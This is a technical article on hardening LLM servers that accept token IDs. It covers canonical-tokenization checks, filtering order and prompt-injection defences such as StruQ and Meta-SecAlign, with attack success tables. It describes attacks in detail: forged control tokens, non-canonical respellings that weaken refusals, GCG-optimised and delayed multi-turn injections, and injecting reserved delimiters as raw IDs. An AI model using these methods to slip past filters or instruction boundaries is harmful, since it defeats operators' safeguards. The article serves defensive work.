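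Older checks looked for the opposite mistake, an image with no placeholder. In the forum thread *Qwen 2.5 Image inference error*, a developer attached one image but left the placeholder out of the prompt, and vLLM rejected the request with an error reporting one image and no matching place for it. That check starts from the attached images, so it misses a placeholder in a request with no image. Comparing the counts of images and placeholders in both directions catches either mistake.

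### The round-trip check on the toy

The round-trip check applies the earlier decode-and-re-encode test to a whole prompt. The table shows its results on the toy tokenizer with merge skipping off and a decoder that keeps control tokens, so ID 6 decodes to "cc".

| Sequence | Decoded text | Re-encoded, parsing off | Result | Re-encoded, parsing on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3,2] | "abc" | [3,2] | passes | [3,2] | passes |
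| [0,1,2] | "abc" | [3,2] | fails | [3,2] | fails |
| [0,4] | "abc" | [3,2] | fails | [3,2] | fails |
| [5] | "abc" | [3,2] | fails | [3,2] | fails |
| [6] | "cc" | [2,2] | fails | [6] | passes |
| [2,2] | "cc" | [2,2] | passes | [6] | fails |
| [1,6] | "bcc" | [4,2] | fails | [1,6] | passes |
| [4,2] | "bcc" | [4,2] | passes | [1,6] | fails |

The parsing setting doesn't change the result for the four spellings of "abc", but it reverses it in the last four rows. With parsing on, a forged control token passes and two harmless letters fail. Of the toy's 64 two-ID sequences, 22 pass with parsing off. Turning it on adds nine that contain the control token and removes two that spell "cc" in ordinary letters, for a total of 29.

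An operator should therefore run the check with parsing off, and only on the caller's content. The server's own markers would fail the check, so the server should add them afterwards. Checking the content separately rarely changes the result, because letters on either side of a marker can't combine.

Re-encoding a long prompt takes time, but byte-pair encoding allows a shortcut. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* cites a result that, if a sequence is canonical so far, you can check whether it stays canonical by testing only its last token together with the next one. In the toy example, [0,1,2] fails at the first pair, because [0,1] decodes to "ab", which encodes to [3]. Merge skipping and characters split between tokens would need separate handling.

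### Reject the sequence or replace it?

When a sequence fails the check, the server can reject the request or replace the sequence with the re-encoded one. Rejection is easier to understand because the caller gets an error and the operator gets a record of an unusual request. But it also blocks harmless callers whose software used a slightly different version of the tokenizer.

Replacement keeps such requests working. The server would turn [0,1,2], [0,4] and [5] into [3,2], so the model would receive "abc" in the form it was mostly trained on. This removes any advantage an attacker might gain from respelling a request to weaken the model's refusal.

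Replacement has three risks:

- With parsing on, the server would replace the letters [2,2] with the control token [6]. A step meant to clean up the prompt would then create a marker that the caller never sent.
- If the decoder drops padding rows, [3,7,2] becomes [3,2]. A filter that had checked the prompt before the replacement might have missed the word "abc", so the filter has to run afterwards.
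- The new sequence may have a different length, so the server has to recalculate length limits and the positions of any images.

Replacement with parsing off seems the better choice for most services that accept IDs from partly trusted callers, provided the server also rejects padding rows and control tokens before decoding anything. It is wrong for training software, which needs the exact tokens the model generated.

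### False alarms from the model's own replies

The model itself may generate a sequence that fails the check, like the non-canonical "HAVING" in the earlier example. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* reports how often two small open models produced non-canonical outputs in German.

| Task | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Qwen, 7 billion parameters |
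|---|---|---|
| Translation | 6% | 18% |
| Spell checking | 10% | 19% |
| Rephrasing | 6% | 5% |
| School maths problems | 22% | 29% |

Non-canonical outputs return in later prompts if a service stores the conversation as IDs. If each reply independently had a 6% chance of being non-canonical, 46% of conversations would contain at least one such reply after ten replies. With a 29% chance, 97% would. The rates for other languages and larger models may be quite different. For example, Google's Gemini model produced non-canonical outputs less than 1% of the time in the same study.

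If the check rejects non-canonical prompts, one non-canonical reply can block the rest of a conversation, because every later prompt contains that reply and adding more tokens normally doesn't make the sequence canonical. The model may also repeat the unusual tokenization. In longer translations by one of OpenAI's models, 88% of words that first appeared in non-canonical form kept that form every time they recurred.

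The server can avoid these false alarms by keeping a record of the IDs the model generated and checking only what the caller adds. If the caller stores the conversation instead, the server needs to confirm that the IDs haven't changed, for example with a cryptographic signature. Accepting any sequence whose text matches an earlier reply would be easier, but it would let a caller replace the reply's IDs with different ones that decode to the same text.

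Another solution is to prevent the model from producing non-canonical sequences. Canonical generation does this during sampling:

1. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token.
2. The software adds random noise to the logarithm of each probability and ranks the tokens by the result.
3. It goes down the ranking and takes the first token that keeps the sequence canonical.

The noise comes from the Gumbel distribution, which makes this equivalent to setting the probability of every non-canonical token to zero and sampling from the rest. If the canonical tokens have a combined probability of q, the software needs fewer than 1/q tests on average, or fewer than 1.06 when q is 0.95.

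In the German experiments, canonical generation lowered scores by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 and added at most 0.003 seconds per token. These comparisons used only outputs in which the two methods differed. Canonical generation therefore seems practical for an operator who runs the engine. It can't repair conversations already stored, and it doesn't affect IDs that a caller makes up.

### Filtering the input the model will read

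The text filter should run after every step that changes the prompt. In vLLM's completions schema, for example, a caller can ask the server to shorten the prompt and choose which end to keep. If the server discards most of the prompt after the filter has checked it, the model receives a different text from the one the filter approved. A request may look harmless as a quotation in a long document but not on its own.

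Truncating a prompt can also create a token sequence that no text produces, even if the caller sent only text. If the server keeps only the last part of a prompt and cuts between the two cl100k tokens for अ, the remaining prompt begins with a single stray byte of that character. This probably does little harm, but it could cause a round-trip check to fail.

Preparing the prompt only once is safer. The server applies the template, encodes the text, shortens the result if necessary, and keeps the final list of IDs. It decodes that list for the filter and, if the text passes, sends the same list to the engine. vLLM has separate render endpoints that appear to return a prepared prompt without generating an answer, so an operator may be able to build this from existing parts.

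The decoded text should keep control tokens visible and distinct from ordinary characters that spell the same thing. For instance, the server could use the markers in the final sequence to build a list of messages, each with its role, and give that list to the filter. A forged marker would then show up as an extra message. This check can't cover prompt embeddings because they have no text to decode.

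### Checking again before the lookup

The engine should check both bounds immediately before it uses an ID to select a row, because the engine itself can create invalid IDs, as in CVE-2026-54234.

The limit at this point should be the number of rows in the table, with no allowance for placeholders, because the engine should already have handled the image positions. The check should also treat fillers such as −1 separately from real tokens. If an ID fails the check, the engine should end only the affected request. Replacing the ID with 0 would keep the server running, but the model would then process a token that nobody sent, and the operator might never notice the fault.

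### Reserved delimiters in StruQ

Even with all these checks in place, a model may still obey an instruction in a web page. The defence in *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) combines control tokens with training so that the model learns which part of a prompt to follow.

The developer supplies an instruction and the untrusted data separately. A front end places them in a fixed format with five reserved tokens, which replace the hash marks, the colon and the words "instruction", "input" and "response" in an older text format. It removes the spellings of these tokens from the data repeatedly, until none remain, because deleting one spelling can create another. For example, if a token were spelled XY, deleting it once from XXYY would leave XY.

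The front end also deletes pairs of ordinary hash marks, because Chen and colleagues found that an attacker could use them as an imitation marker with some success. This also removes heading marks from harmless documents, since many people use two hash marks to format a heading.

New tokens have no learned meaning, so Chen and colleagues initialized each one with the vector of the word or symbol it replaced. In their experiments, fine-tuning alone was not enough to teach the model a new vector from scratch. They then trained the model on a mix of ordinary examples and examples with an extra instruction in the data, which the correct answer always ignored.

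The table shows how often attacks succeeded against two models with 7 billion parameters.

| Attack | Llama | Llama with StruQ | Mistral | Mistral with StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reply and new instruction, with the real delimiters | 96% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| The same with slightly altered delimiters, highest result | 96% | 1% | 96% | 1% |
| Injection written and improved by another model | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
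| Injection optimised with GCG | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

StruQ works very well against attacks that people wrote by hand and much less well against GCG, which uses the model's gradients to choose tokens. Removing the exact spellings can't stop an attacker from using similar ones, so the low attack success rate in the second row must come mainly from the training.

### StruQ's successors

SecAlign keeps the separation between instructions and data but changes the training. The model is given a prompt with an injection and two possible answers, and learns to prefer the answer to the real instruction over the answer to the injected one. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) reports that this training could make a large model much less useful. SecAlign always put the training injections at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore the last instruction in its input,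 even if it came from the user.

Placing half of these injections at the beginning corrected the problem. On AgentDojo, a test of agents that use tools, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model went from completing 15.5% of ordinary tasks to completing 84.5%. Attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time, compared with 14.7% for the undefended model. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) links similar shortcuts in defensive training to false refusals and weaker reasoning on harmless input.

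Meta-SecAlign gives untrusted data its own message role, called "input". *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) objects that the system must already know which content is dangerous before it can assign that role. The objection is too strong for tool results and web pages, which software can label by source without judging what they contain. It is more convincing when a trusted user pastes a stranger's email into a message.

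A label can also lose its effect in later turns. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tested the 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign model on injections designed to take effect after a later message. None succeeded in the turn when the model first read them, but 11.8% succeeded in the next turn, when a harmless user message triggered the instruction already in the conversation history.

### Why these defences need closed ID input

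StruQ and Meta-SecAlign depend on the server to keep the reserved delimiters out of untrusted data. For Meta-SecAlign, Chen and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker can't change message roles or the library that builds the model's input, and that text in the input role can't escape that role. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) applies the method and, much like StruQ, repeatedly filters the delimiters from participants' text to keep it from escaping.

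A filter of this kind removes the text spellings of delimiters, so it has nothing to remove from a list of token IDs. If an operator's software accepted a user's data as token IDs and joined it to a trusted instruction, the user could include a delimiter's ID. The model would then receive the same vector it learned to associate with a real boundary. The published tests don't measure how often such an attack would succeed, but the server would no longer control the separation between the instruction and the data.

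A serving stack can prevent this injection by refusing token IDs as input for the data, or by searching those IDs for reserved delimiters before joining the data to the rest of the prompt. Filtering the decoded text is not a safe substitute, because many decoders drop control tokens by default.

Chen, Wang and Carlini (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, train the vectors of a few new special tokens to make the model more resistant to injections, and leave the rest of the model unchanged. A developer places these tokens before the prompt when security matters and omits them when it doesn't. A caller who can write the entire ID sequence could leave them out, so the server should add them once it has accepted the caller's input.
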